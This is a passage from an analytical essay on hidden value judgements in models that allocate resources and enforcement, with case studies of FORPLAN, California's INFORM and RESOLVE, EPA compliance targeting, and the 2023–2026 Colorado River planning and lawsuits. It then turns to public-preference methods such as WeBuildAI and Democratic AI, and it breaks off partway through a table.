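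Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 20 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20 per cent, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that being 20 per cent confident of something is different from accepting a further hypothesis about one's confidence. Jeffrey is probably right, but an agency needs a published figure, and somebody has to choose the model that produces it.

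Gregor Betz offered a more practical version of the reply in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). Scientists can hedge a claim, by giving a range instead of a number or saying what follows if an assumption holds, until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt.

Separating estimates from value judgements works well for the final decision in the fishery. The analyst reports a 20 per cent chance of collapse, and a minister who answers to parliament chooses the threshold for acceptable risk. Software makes this easier, because the threshold can be a separate input that only a public body may change.

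It works less well for the earlier choices. If the chance of collapse is 8 per cent under one reasonable assumption about natural deaths and 20 per cent under another, the analyst can report both, and a minister with a threshold of 10 per cent will learn that the closure depends on this assumption. But a model with 12 such choices, each with two reasonable options, has 4,096 versions. The analyst will probably run only a few and must choose which. A range wide enough to cover every version, say 2 to 60 per cent, would be very unlikely to be wrong, but it would not help the minister decide, whether the threshold was 10 or 50 per cent.

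Analysts therefore can't hand over every judgement, but they can hand over the threshold and the few assumptions most likely to change the decision. A system that produces figures every day, such as Thailand's iWASAM, would also need a rule for how much water to release given each range, and a public body could choose that rule in advance.

### FORPLAN

The US Forest Service faced many of these problems when it planned the national forests in the 1980s. It used a linear program called FORPLAN to schedule logging and other activities over many decades. FORPLAN usually maximised present net value, which is the discounted value of what a forest would produce minus the discounted costs. Scenery and wildlife had no market price, unlike timber, so the agency had to either estimate a value for them or include them in some other way.

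The agency mostly used constraints. In its own critique of its planning, Hoekstra and colleagues reported that estimated prices for goods without a market had played a minimal role in land-use decisions. Economists and analysts told them that changing these prices would have altered a plan's total value but hardly affected its allocations. Planners also typically capped demand at the level of use they expected. If they expected 10,000 hikers, room for another thousand was worth nothing in the model, even if better trails would have attracted those extra hikers.

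Such a constraint, like the river's floor in the district example, hides a judgement about how much protection is worth unless somebody calculates its shadow price. Hoekstra and colleagues doubted that forest planners had calculated such costs in most cases, because the planners did so little sensitivity testing. Without those calculations, neither a timber company nor a hiking club could learn what a given limit on logging cost.

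The regulations added to the imbalance by requiring planners to calculate how much timber to sell and when, but not to treat other resources in equal detail. Analysts complained that timber received too much emphasis as a result. The program's size limits also forced analysts to average over different pieces of land. Planners had largely ignored the local district rangers, who knew that land best and had to carry out the plans.

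Such weaknesses matter more because people treated the results as more than rough guidance. Of 47 analysts and planners who answered one questionnaire, 34 said the analysis had a moderate or strong influence on decisions, and there was concern that people "took FORPLAN and its results as gospel". Yet 31 of the 47 reported problems with the documentation or computer records. On several forests, later analysts couldn't reproduce critical analyses, and some of the files had disappeared, so if an assumption was recorded only in those files, nobody can now find out whom it favoured.

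Critics outside the agency complained about the whole process. Teeguarden consulted 86 people from the agency, industry, environmental groups and elsewhere, and wrote that many of them considered planning too complex, technical and expensive. Some thought it had taken so long that the public could no longer take part effectively.

Even so, 37 of the 47 respondents wanted to keep FORPLAN. Many considered it the best available tool for developing alternatives and showing the trade-offs between them. Twenty-one said that such tools had helped the agency move from planning each resource separately to planning them together, while ten said the tools had hindered this change. These are the opinions of people who worked with the program, not of the public. Most of the faults they describe come from how the agency used it. Analysts spent most of their time building models and had little left to work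 out what the models implied.

### INFORM and RESOLVE

Ziaja compares two newer systems from California. INFORM helps state and federal officials decide when to release water from reservoirs along the Sacramento River. RESOLVE helps the state's utilities commission plan which power sources electricity companies should build. RESOLVE doesn't allocate a natural resource, but it is a useful contrast because the state developed it differently.

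| | INFORM | RESOLVE |
|---|---|---|
| How law enters | Numerical values for competing goals, minimum river flows, and operators' informal practices | Limits on emissions and requirements for a reliable supply, within which the model minimises cost |
| Who took part | Technical experts from research and government, largely by invitation | Meetings open to anyone, but attended in practice by industry insiders |
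| Who had the final say | The group, by consensus | The commission and its modellers |
| What outsiders can check | Inputs, through public records requests | The model and its data, which are public |

INFORM gives flood control the highest value and hydropower the lowest. The law sets these priorities through statutes, negotiated agreements and court rulings, which don't reduce to a single scale. The designers also learned from interviews that reservoir operators sometimes felt free to depart slightly from the written rules, and they built these departures into the software. Years later, none of the researchers Ziaja interviewed could remember what those settings were. INFORM may therefore be applying exceptions to the law that no legislature approved.

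INFORM's attention to how operators really work was partly a strength, since software that ignored this might have given them useless advice. According to Ziaja, studies over several years found that INFORM did better than normal reservoir management on hydropower, water in the river, and supply to farms and cities. But it didn't model how its releases affect the water temperature for threatened species, so a better score for water in the river may not mean better conditions for fish.

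RESOLVE is simpler and more open, but it also contains hidden judgements. It divides California into 11 zones without local power lines and represents a year's weather with 37 non-consecutive days. These simplifications make it fast, but it can't follow a heatwave from one day to the next. Its results depend largely on energy prices, which the modellers choose. It also leaves out contracts that grid authorities can impose on companies, although these contracts can change the price of power.

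People could misunderstand a model even when it was open. Ziaja found that even informed members of RESOLVE's advisory group routinely misunderstood its limits. The interviews gave no sign that people misunderstood INFORM, although its mathematics was so difficult that an eminent water expert who endorsed the project admitted he couldn't follow it. INFORM's advisers were a stable group of specialists who met regularly, whereas RESOLVE's came from more varied backgrounds and the commission's staff changed often. With only two cases, it is hard to know which of these differences mattered.

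In both cases, people without technical training had almost no role. The public meetings on RESOLVE took place during working hours and covered specialised matters, so few people could contribute unless it was their job. The experts on the Sacramento may have understood INFORM very well, but a fishing community downstream had no obvious way to learn that the model left out water temperature.

### Which polluters get the government's attention

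Agencies also have to decide how to allocate their efforts to protect public waters. In 2019 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began an initiative to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act by 2022. This covers the most serious breaches of permits to discharge into rivers, lakes and other surface waters, including failure to report. Machine learning seemed promising because an earlier study, which the Stanford research institute SIEPR describes, had found that it could double the number of violations detected without more inspections.

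In *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) built prototype models for choosing which facilities to target and examined how two design choices affected the result.

The first was which permits to include. The initiative covered individual permits, which a state writes for one facility, but postponed general permits, which cover many similar facilities, because states didn't yet have to send the EPA electronic reports for them. Some states give sewage plants general permits where others would give them individual ones, so this choice left out 42 per cent of the country's sewage plants. On average, minorities made up 24 per cent of the population around facilities with general permits, compared with about 19 per cent around those with individual permits (30 per cent for large facilities and 17 per cent for the far more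 numerous small ones). Leaving out general permits therefore shifted attention away from areas with more minority residents. The comparison is a little rough, because general permits also include many for stormwater from building sites and factories.

The second choice was what to predict. The EPA wanted to reduce the number of facilities in serious breach, so a plant slightly over the threshold counted as much as one far over it. That goal suits classification, which predicts whether a facility will be in breach, rather than regression, which predicts how far it will exceed its limits. The difference could matter a great deal, because among individual permits that reported nitrogen and had serious breaches, a single facility accounted for 40 per cent of the total excess in percentage terms.

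The researchers trained both kinds of model on the same 27 inputs and had each select 1,392 facilities. About half the selections were the same.

| | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Selected facilities that were in serious breach | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess over limits, all pollutants combined | 116 | 210 |
| Minority share of the local population | 16.7% | 19% |
| People per square mile nearby | about 400 | nearly 700 |

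The facilities selected by regression had bigger violations and were in more densely populated areas with somewhat more minority residents, but local incomes hardly differed. The pattern was similar when Benami and colleagues selected facilities using actual discharges instead of predictions, so the difference came mainly from the choice of target, not from errors in the models.

A shift of about two percentage points in the minority share is modest, and classification isn't necessarily wrong, since small violators may be cheaper to bring back into compliance. The regression model also contained value judgements. To combine pollutants, the researchers took the percentage by which each exceeded its limit and, following the EPA's thresholds, divided it by 40 for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen and by 20 for toxic ones such as cyanide. Each percentage point over a toxic limit therefore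 counted twice as much as one over a conventional limit, although nobody had shown that it did twice the harm. Using percentages also meant that an excess of 50 units over a limit of 100 counted the same as 500 over a limit of 1,000.

The researchers also filled gaps in the numerical records with zeros, assuming that a missing figure meant no detectable discharge. That may often be right, but they note that many people believe missing reports tend to hide other problems. More than half of the permits in serious breach were classed that way because of missing reports. If those facilities were otherwise within their limits, the EPA could have met its target by collecting the missing reports, without reducing pollution.

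The study only simulated the selections, so it can't show which communities would have ended up with cleaner water. But writing the models made the EPA's choices easier to see. Benami told Stanford University News (2021) that breaking the initiative into steps for a computer "forced a conversation about making implicit decisions explicit". An official who chose facilities by experience might have favoured the same areas without leaving anything to compare.

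### Finding the judgements that matter

The simplest remedy is an assumption register, which lists each choice in a model, who made it, why, and what the alternatives were. With a register, INFORM's researchers would still know which exceptions they had built in. Ziaja suggests questions that could guide a register, such as how the model represents conflict, whether outsiders can verify its inputs, who decides which stakeholders are relevant, and how the designers settle disagreements. She intends them mainly for advocacy groups that already have some technical staff.

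A register can list only the choices its authors noticed. It can also be too long to use because, as Ziaja writes, "transparency tends to provide detail, not clarity". If a court ordered an agency to publish 500 assumptions, readers might miss the three that determine who gets water.

Sensitivity tests can help to find those three. An analyst changes an assumption, reruns the model and checks whether the allocation changes. In the district with 100 units of water and a floor of 20 for the river, water was valued at 2 a unit for the farms and 5 for the city. If the true value for the farms is between 0 and 5, the city still gets 30 units and the farms 50. Above 5, the farms get 80 and the city gets nothing. The district therefore doesn't need to settle whether the value is 2 or 3, as long as it is sure the value is below 5.

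Changing one assumption at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together, and testing every combination soon takes too many runs. The analyst also chooses how far to vary each number. Above all, these tests can't reveal effects on anything the model leaves out. If a model doesn't include household wells, for example, changing the value of crops won't show what happens to those wells.

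For that, an agency needs alternative models with a different structure, preferably from a team with different interests. The rival versions of the Red River problem provided such alternatives for flood goals, and the two Clean Water Act models provided them for enforcement. But alternative models are expensive, and they often share the same data and therefore the same gaps. When they disagree, somebody has to choose between them. Averaging the results is also a choice, since it gives each model equal weight whether or not it deserves it. An agency could also pick the model whose answer it prefers, unless it had to say in advance how it would choose.

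No agency can put every modelling choice to a public vote, and most choices don't warrant one, but an agency could require its analysts to report any assumption for which a reasonable alternative would move more than, say, 5 per cent of the water from one group of users to another. The 5 per cent threshold would also be a value judgement, but a legislature could debate it.

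## The Colorado River, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the US government tried several of these remedies on the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs the river's largest dams, compared rival plans in hundreds of simulated futures and gave the public a website for testing their own plans.

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the Upper Basin. Water they don't use flows into Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and then into Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam. Lake Mead supplies the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada, which may together use 7.5 million acre-feet in a normal year. An acre-foot, about 1,230 cubic metres, covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.

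The rules for running the two reservoirs dated from 2007 and expired in 2026. By then, 26 years of drought had drained both to record lows. In June 2023, Reclamation formally began an environmental impact statement, the report in which a federal agency compares its options before a major decision. Reclamation published a draft in January 2026 and the final version in July.

### Why one forecast was not enough

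Reclamation used to estimate risk by simulating the river under a set of possible sequences of future flows, called an ensemble. If Lake Powell fell too low in 10 sequences out of 100, Reclamation put the risk at 10 per cent.

That percentage depends heavily on the choice of ensemble. Suppose Lake Powell falls too low in 10 out of 100 sequences that resemble the past century, but in 40 out of 100 that resemble the years since 2000. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on one's beliefs about the climate. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft, scientists expect the river to become drier but don't agree on how much, or on how likely each possibility is. Decision scientists call this deep uncertainty. An agency that trusts one ensemble may overlook plausible disasters if that ensemble is too wet, or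 impose needless cuts if it is too dry.

The Bureau of Reclamation began investing heavily in better predictions in 2004, but they improved only a little. In the summary of its final statement, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the bureau concedes that the risk projections in earlier plans did not convey the real danger and contributed to "insufficient protection against the ongoing drought". The admission is believable because it reflects badly on the bureau's work.

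### Building 1,200 futures

The replacement was decision making under deep uncertainty, a family of methods that test each plan under a very wide range of conditions without assigning probabilities to them. Reclamation had first used these methods on the Colorado in a 2012 study with the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

The method needs a set of plans to test. Researchers have used evolutionary search, which returns an approximate Pareto set, to find operating rules for Lake Mead, and Reclamation funded some of this work. Its public website also included hundreds of ready-made strategies, but the appendix doesn't explain how the agency generated them. Officials wrote the alternatives that the government formally compared in the impact statement, using proposals and ideas from states, tribes, conservation groups and other federal agencies.

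For the draft, Reclamation assembled 400 streamflow traces, each a possible sequence of river flows from January 2027 to December 2060. The agency chose them to cover conditions outside the historical record and to leave few gaps in the range of possible futures. It combined each trace with three starting reservoir levels, which made 1,200 futures. The Colorado River Simulation System, a computer program, then calculated reservoir levels and water deliveries for every alternative in every future. Other models used these results to estimate electricity production, water temperature, dust, and numbers of smallmouth bass, an invasive fish.

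The final statement refers to 400 futures instead of 1,200. A likely reason is that by July 2026 Reclamation had a much better idea of how full the reservoirs would be in January, so it no longer needed three starting levels.

### One goal in four parts

Robustness is the share of futures in which a plan meets a stated goal:

robustness = futures in which the plan meets the goal ÷ futures tested

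A goal has four parts: a quantity to track over time, a threshold, the preferred side of the threshold, and how often the quantity must be on that side. For Lake Powell, the goal is for the surface elevation to be more than 3,500 feet above sea level in every month.

The threshold comes from the design of Glen Canyon Dam. Below 3,490 feet, water can't reach the turbines, so the dam produces no electricity. The water can then leave only through lower pipes called the river outlet works, and Reclamation doubts that these can safely carry the whole river for long. The goal is set ten feet higher to leave a margin.

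The computer scores a plan by checking one future at a time. A future counts as a success if the lake stays above 3,500 feet in all 408 months of the draft's 34-year period, and as a failure otherwise. A plan that succeeds in 900 of the 1,200 futures has a robustness of 75 per cent.

This scoring ignores how badly a plan fails. Suppose one plan lets the lake drop below 3,500 feet for one month in half of the futures, and another leaves it there for ten years in 40 per cent of them. The first has a robustness of 50 per cent and the second 60 per cent, although most people would probably prefer the first. If the goal required the lake to stay at or above 3,500 feet in only 90 per cent of months, the first plan would score 100 per cent, because the lake could be below that level for up to 40 months.

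A robustness of 75 per cent also doesn't mean a 75 per cent chance of success, because nobody claims that the 1,200 futures are equally likely. Reclamation therefore uses the scores mainly to rank plans. But it mistakenly treats them as probabilities in its own summary, where it writes that a higher percentage makes it "more likely" that Lake Powell will remain above the level the turbines need.

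The ranking can also depend on the mix of futures. Suppose plan A succeeds in 90 per cent of wet futures and 20 per cent of dry ones, while plan B succeeds in 70 and 50 per cent. B has the higher overall success rate, 60 per cent to 55, if there are equal numbers of wet and dry futures, but A leads by 72.5 per cent to 65 if there are three wet futures for every dry one. An agency that counts every future once therefore weights wet and dry conditions by how many futures of each it includes, whether or not it intends to. The final statement reduces this problem by also reporting some results separately for four levels of dryness, so readers can focus on the levels they consider realistic.

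### Finding the conditions of failure

The only machine learning the appendix describes is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that searches for simple rules to separate one group of cases from another. Reclamation used it to identify the river conditions that would make each plan fail.

Reclamation first described every future with 15 statistics, such as the flow in the driest year and the average flow in the driest decade. For each plan and statistic, it used PRIM to look for a dividing value such that the plan succeeded in about 90 per cent of the futures on the safe side. For example, if the driest decade averages more than 12 million acre-feet a year in 500 futures, and a plan keeps Lake Powell high enough in 450 of them, the rule "safe above 12 million" passes. Reclamation then kept the statistic that was best on average at predicting failures. PRIM can combine several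 statistics, but Reclamation used one at a time so that people could understand the rules.

One alternative, Supply Driven, would set releases from Lake Powell according to the river's recent flow. The draft's PRIM analysis showed that under this plan the lake would probably fall below 3,500 feet if any ten-year drought averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Anyone who expects another decade like that in the next 34 years can conclude that the plan would probably fail to keep the lake above 3,500 feet, without having to trust a forecast. This is much more useful to a state negotiator than a 37 per cent risk calculated from a disputed ensemble.

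The rules predict success more reliably than failure. Reclamation required predictions of success to be 90 per cent accurate but set no minimum for predictions of failure, so a plan might still succeed fairly often where the rules predict it will fail. An agency that cared more about avoiding needless cuts could have applied the 90 per cent standard to predictions of failure instead. Choosing these settings for the algorithm involves deciding how much evidence is enough, which is the problem Rudner described.

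### Who chose the goals and who could take part

The draft contains more than 100 robustness and vulnerability analyses for 17 resources, from water deliveries to fish and recreation. Bureau of Reclamation staff defined the goals for water deliveries and reservoir levels. For many of the other resources, the Bureau consulted outside experts, starting in May 2024, with three to six meetings per resource. The participants it names are federal agencies, a government research centre for the Grand Canyon, and consulting firms. According to the final statement, they considered how severe a failure would be, what had happened in the past, and what people could expect if current operations and recent flows continued.

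The public could take part through the website, which Reclamation and the company Virga Labs launched in November 2023. Users could design rules for Lower Basin cuts and Lake Powell releases, test them in the river model under thousands of possible futures, and set their own goals. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. Reclamation also gave six training webinars in 2023, which tribes, cities, irrigation districts and environmental groups attended.

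The website let outsiders change what the government tested, which the public could hardly have done with FORPLAN. It played a major role in shaping an alternative called Maximum Operational Flexibility, which grew out of a proposal by a group of conservation organisations. National Park Service and wildlife officials also used it to work out goals for another alternative, Enhanced Coordination.

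Still, 791 users is about one for every 50,000 people who depend on the river, and Reclamation doesn't say how many were water professionals. The appendix assumes that many people learned a lot from the site, but its only evidence is the number of users and their steady use. Although people could set any goal they liked on the website, the goals in the official analysis came from the agencies and their experts.

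The public could also comment on the draft during a conventional 45-day comment period, which ended on 2 March 2026. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, it drew 18,127 submissions, including more than 17,000 form letters and 785 unique submissions. Some of the supporting data came late for commenters. The page for USGS's *Modeled dissolved oxygen and water temperature in the Colorado River* (2026), which holds model results for the river below Glen Canyon Dam, is dated 3 March, a day after comments closed.

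The most important negotiations were far less open than the modelling. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that the seven states spent years in closed-door meetings. The basin's 30 tribes hold large water rights but have no formal place in talks between the states, according to Grist's *Nevada preached peace on the Colorado River*. The Interior Department consulted the tribes separately, through monthly calls, technical workgroups and government-to-government meetings.

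### What the simulations left to judgement

The final statement tested six alternatives, including one that officials added after the draft. The table shows how often each one kept the two reservoirs above the chosen levels in every month from 2027 to 2039. The chosen level for Lake Mead is 975 feet, 25 feet above the point where Hoover Dam can no longer produce electricity. Lake Powell would be in danger if the river's average flow over the first ten years were at or below the figure in the last column. Flows and cuts are in millions of acre-feet a year, and the largest cuts include assumptions about Mexico's share.

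| Alternative | Largest cut | Lake Powell robustness | Lake Mead robustness | Danger to Lake Powell at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by seniority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
| Supply Driven, cuts in proportion | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
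| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

No alternative is best at everything. Maximum Operational Flexibility protects Lake Powell most often but allows the largest cuts to the Lower Basin, while No Action has the smallest planned cuts and the emptiest reservoirs. The analysis shows this trade-off but doesn't determine how many farms should go without water to make Glen Canyon Dam safer.

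Which of two plans looks safer can depend on the measure. Basic Coordination is less robust for Lake Powell than Supply Driven, but Supply Driven gets into danger at a higher flow, and on that basis the Bureau of Reclamation calls it the most vulnerable of the plans that would change the rules. The two columns cover different periods and measure slightly different things, and an advocate for either plan could quote the column that favors it.

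Choosing which plans to test was a more important judgement. All the alternatives include compulsory cuts in the Lower Basin, and several assume that the Upper Basin will save some water, up to 350,000 acre-feet a year in one case. But as the final statement's summary describes them, none has the federal government force the Upper Basin to use less. The geographic scope starts at Lake Powell, and the statement leaves out any steps the upstream states might take to save water. Reclamation had a legal reason, since it doesn't believe it has the same power upstream. But the effect resembles that of the electricity company that excluded any grid without its coal plants. The analysis doesn't show how well the reservoirs would do if all seven states had to take cuts.

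### From no agreement to a decision

Reclamation left a preferred alternative out of the draft to give the states more time to agree. The Lower Basin states offered some new cuts, but the Upper Basin states offered none. The Upper Basin states said the shrinking snowpack was already cutting their supply while they still had to send a fixed amount of water downstream. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called all seven governors together several times, which his department said no secretary had done in modern times, but they didn't reach a deal.

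Conservation groups had asked Reclamation to build a plan from whatever the analysis showed would work. In the *Conservation Groups' Joint Comment Letter*, they also warned against a framework that "institutionalizes emergency management as a substitute for proactive planning". Officials developed the Preferred Alternative in spring 2026, after public comments had closed. It appeared in the final statement on 31 July, and Burgum approved it on 21 August.

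The Preferred Alternative is a framework for making rules until 2036. It sets wide ranges, such as 5 to 12 million acre-feet for yearly releases from Lake Powell, and the Department of the Interior will issue specific rules inside those ranges, usually for two years at a time. Reclamation can't simulate a range, so it simulated one set of rules that would fit within the framework. The 58 per cent in the table is the result for those rules. The department's decision, *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), makes clear that the department isn't adopting their specific cuts or the way they divide them. Its future rules could therefore perform much better or worse than the ones the public saw tested.

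The analysis informed this decision but did not determine it. Maximum Operational Flexibility ranks first for Lake Powell's robustness, and the Preferred Alternative ranks third. Interior accepted more danger to the dam than under the two most protective plans in exchange for smaller average cuts and larger releases downstream. In the driest group of futures, the chosen plan left Lake Mead below 975 feet in 49 per cent of months, compared with 56 and 59 per cent for those two, so there was a reasonable case for it. But the department's conclusion that the plan "appropriately balances" the trade-offs is a value judgement, and neither document gives weights that would let a reader check it.

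The simulations probably had some influence on the decision. The 3,500-foot level that Reclamation used to test plans is also the level at which the decision requires officials to consult on emergency action. The documents can't show whether Interior would have chosen differently without the models, because the same officials were responsible for both the models and the decision.

The river also became drier while they worked. The January draft treated 2012 to 2021 as the driest decade on record. By July, Reclamation expected the decade ending in 2026 to be drier still, with an average flow of about 11.5 million acre-feet a year. Under the chosen plan, as modelled, Lake Powell is in danger if a decade's average falls to 10.1 million, about 12 per cent below the new record. The margin against the old record was about 14 per cent.

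### Cuts ordered and cuts allowed

Burgum also signed rules for 2027 and 2028 that impose much smaller cuts than the ten-year framework allows. The state-by-state amounts come from Colorado Politics' *Nevada sues Trump administration over Colorado River cuts* (2026).

| State | Normal yearly share (acre-feet) | Yearly cut, 2027–2028 (acre-feet) | Cut as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% |
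| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
| Lower Basin | 7,500,000 | 1,250,000 | 17% |

The three states also agreed to contribute and store another 700,000 acre-feet over the same period. The division of the cuts follows the states' own proposal, and these are the only cuts now in force.

Until 2036, the framework allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, or 40 per cent of the Lower Basin's normal supply, though Interior hasn't ordered cuts of that size. If the states don't agree on how to share later cuts, existing water rights will determine how they are shared. Arizona would then suffer most, because the Central Arizona Project, the canal system that serves Phoenix and Tucson, has junior rights. The river has recently supplied 36 per cent of Arizona's water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Trump administration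 plan for Colorado River cutbacks* (2026).

The difference between the two figures matters a great deal for Nevada. It says it could lose 71 per cent of its water under the plan, but Grist reports that this is the state's own reading of a worst case, in which the reservoirs keep falling and the Lower Basin states fail to agree. Nevada has reduced its yearly use to under 200,000 acre-feet, less than the 250,000 it may still take after the cut now in force. In the worst case, it would have less than 90,000, under half of what it used in 2025.

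### Electricity and fish at Glen Canyon Dam

In 2026, Interior gave priority to protecting Glen Canyon Dam. After the smallest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, it cut the year's planned release from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6 million, and ordered extra water from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream. Both measures helped keep Lake Powell above 3,490 feet, which protects the dam's outlet pipes and keeps its turbines running.

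They don't settle the conflict between generating electricity and protecting native fish below the dam. As Lake Powell falls, warmer water flows through the turbines into the Grand Canyon, and invasive fish such as smallmouth bass can pass through the dam and breed. Operators can cool the river by releasing deeper water through the outlet works, but that water bypasses the turbines and generates no electricity. Forgoing these releases saves power customers money but increases the risk to native fish.

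The August decision dealt mainly with how much water leaves the dam in a year. A separate 2016 plan governs the timing of releases within the year, so officials weigh power against cooling water under that plan, not when choosing among the six alternatives. The US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded on 13 August that the new framework was likely to harm two native fish, the humpback chub and the razorback sucker, but unlikely to threaten their survival as species. The framework therefore passed the legal test for endangered species, which doesn't require the government to choose the best plan for the fish.

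### The Upper Basin and the lawsuits

The Lower Basin's main complaint is that it has to take all the new compulsory cuts. Reclamation controls Lake Mead and deliveries from it but has no comparable authority to reduce what people upstream take from the river. Colorado's negotiator, Becky Mitchell, says that the Upper Basin states already strictly regulate water use and impose mandatory reductions when supplies are low. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, accuses the federal government of refusing to hold those states to "the water deliveries they owe Arizona".

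The dispute goes back to the Colorado River Compact of 1922, under which the Upper Basin states must not cause the flow past Lee Ferry, just below Glen Canyon Dam, to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. The Lower Basin treats this as a duty to deliver water. The Upper Basin argues that it isn't responsible if the climate, and not its own use, reduces the river. In the final statement's simulations, the median ten-year flow at Lee Ferry under the chosen plan, as modelled, is 73.9 million acre-feet in the driest group of futures. The model can't be used to determine whether such a shortfall would mean that the Upper Basin had broken the compact.

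Nevada sued the Interior Department on 24 August, three days after the decision. Riquelmy, in *Nevada files suit over Colorado River plan*, reports that the state wants a judge to stop the plan and cancel the decision and the impact statement. Nevada argues that officials failed to meaningfully consider the harm from very large cuts, gave no information about the economic effects on millions of users, and passed over an alternative from the Lower Basin states. Nevada's chief negotiator, John Entsminger, objects mainly to the forced cuts over ten years. He says the deal the states had shaken hands on was the two-year one.

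As reported, these arguments are objections to what Reclamation measured and which plans it tested, not to the flow traces, the river model or PRIM. If Nevada is right about the economic effects, the analysis omitted an attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. Interior will presumably answer that it did evaluate socioeconomic effects, so the court may have to decide whether it did so in enough detail.

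Arizona asked to join the case on 16 October. It argues that the framework could allow releases from Lake Powell well below what the compact requires, and that the largest cuts could dry up the Central Arizona Project and even reach farms around Yuma. Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona joins Nevada's lawsuit vs. US over Colorado River cuts* reports that the state isn't challenging the separate Lower Basin plan for cuts, which Interior also approved. Arizona helped write that plan, though it will lose more water under it than any other state. The plan's cuts have already begun, while the cuts the states are fighting may never happen. The states probably accept the plan's cuts because they agreed to them, and oppose the others because they didn't.

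The Central Arizona Project filed a request to join less than two weeks after the state, and KJZZ reported on 2 November that the case would take a while. The new rules took effect on 1 October, and the suit doesn't ask the court to pause them immediately, according to the water lawyer Cynthia Campbell in KJZZ's *Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada* (2026). Arizona has also kept open the option of suing the Upper Basin states, which could take the compact dispute to the Supreme Court. If Nevada wins its case, Interior may have to redo the plan. Reclamation could then rerun the same models, but it would first have to decide whether to test a plan in which the Upper Basin also takes cuts.

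## Asking the public what the system should aim at

On the Colorado River, agencies and their experts wrote the official goals, and the public commented on the results. An agency could instead ask the people affected what an allocation should achieve and build the objective from their answers. The United States did something like this for donated kidneys. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the system of the early 2000s took into account how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether it was fair to elderly patients and to different demographic groups. A 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation produced a new formula that weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

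A district that expects a drought next summer can't wait that long. Researchers have tested several faster methods, mostly on problems smaller than allocating a river's water.

### Models that vote for their makers

412 Food Rescue is an American charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that can use it. Somebody has to choose which organisation gets each donation. A nearby one saves the volunteer a long drive, but a distant one may serve poorer people. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to design an algorithm for this choice.

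Participants compared pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the food. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 19 participants, who each made 45 comparisons. The recipients differed in seven features, including distance, local poverty and how recently they had received a donation.

Software can turn such answers into a formula by looking for weights that reproduce a person's choices. Suppose a volunteer will accept 2 extra kilometres of driving for each extra percentage point of poverty. Her formula is:

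score = 2 × poverty rate − distance

One participant's model gives a score of 40 to an organisation 20 kilometres away in an area with 30 per cent poverty, and 26 to one 4 kilometres away in an area with 15 per cent poverty, so it ranks the distant one higher. In WeBuildAI, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings into a recommendation, which staff then see with an explanation.

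Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, trusted the joint algorithm, and thought it fair. When applied to past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. These results are encouraging, but people tend to think well of things they helped build, and the distribution figures come from old records. The team also warns that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

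Comparisons like these don't show what people think of options that aren't on the list. An irrigator asked to compare two ways of sharing a water shortage, for example, can't answer that the city should fix its leaking pipes first. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the case of assigning pupils to schools to argue that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social justice.

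### A rule trained to win votes

People may also find it hard to judge a rule before they have experienced it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people play an investment game under rival redistribution rules and then vote. The players, recruited online in the UK and the US, played in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and the redistribution rule divided it among the players.

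The team compared its learned rule with three standard ones. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
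| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

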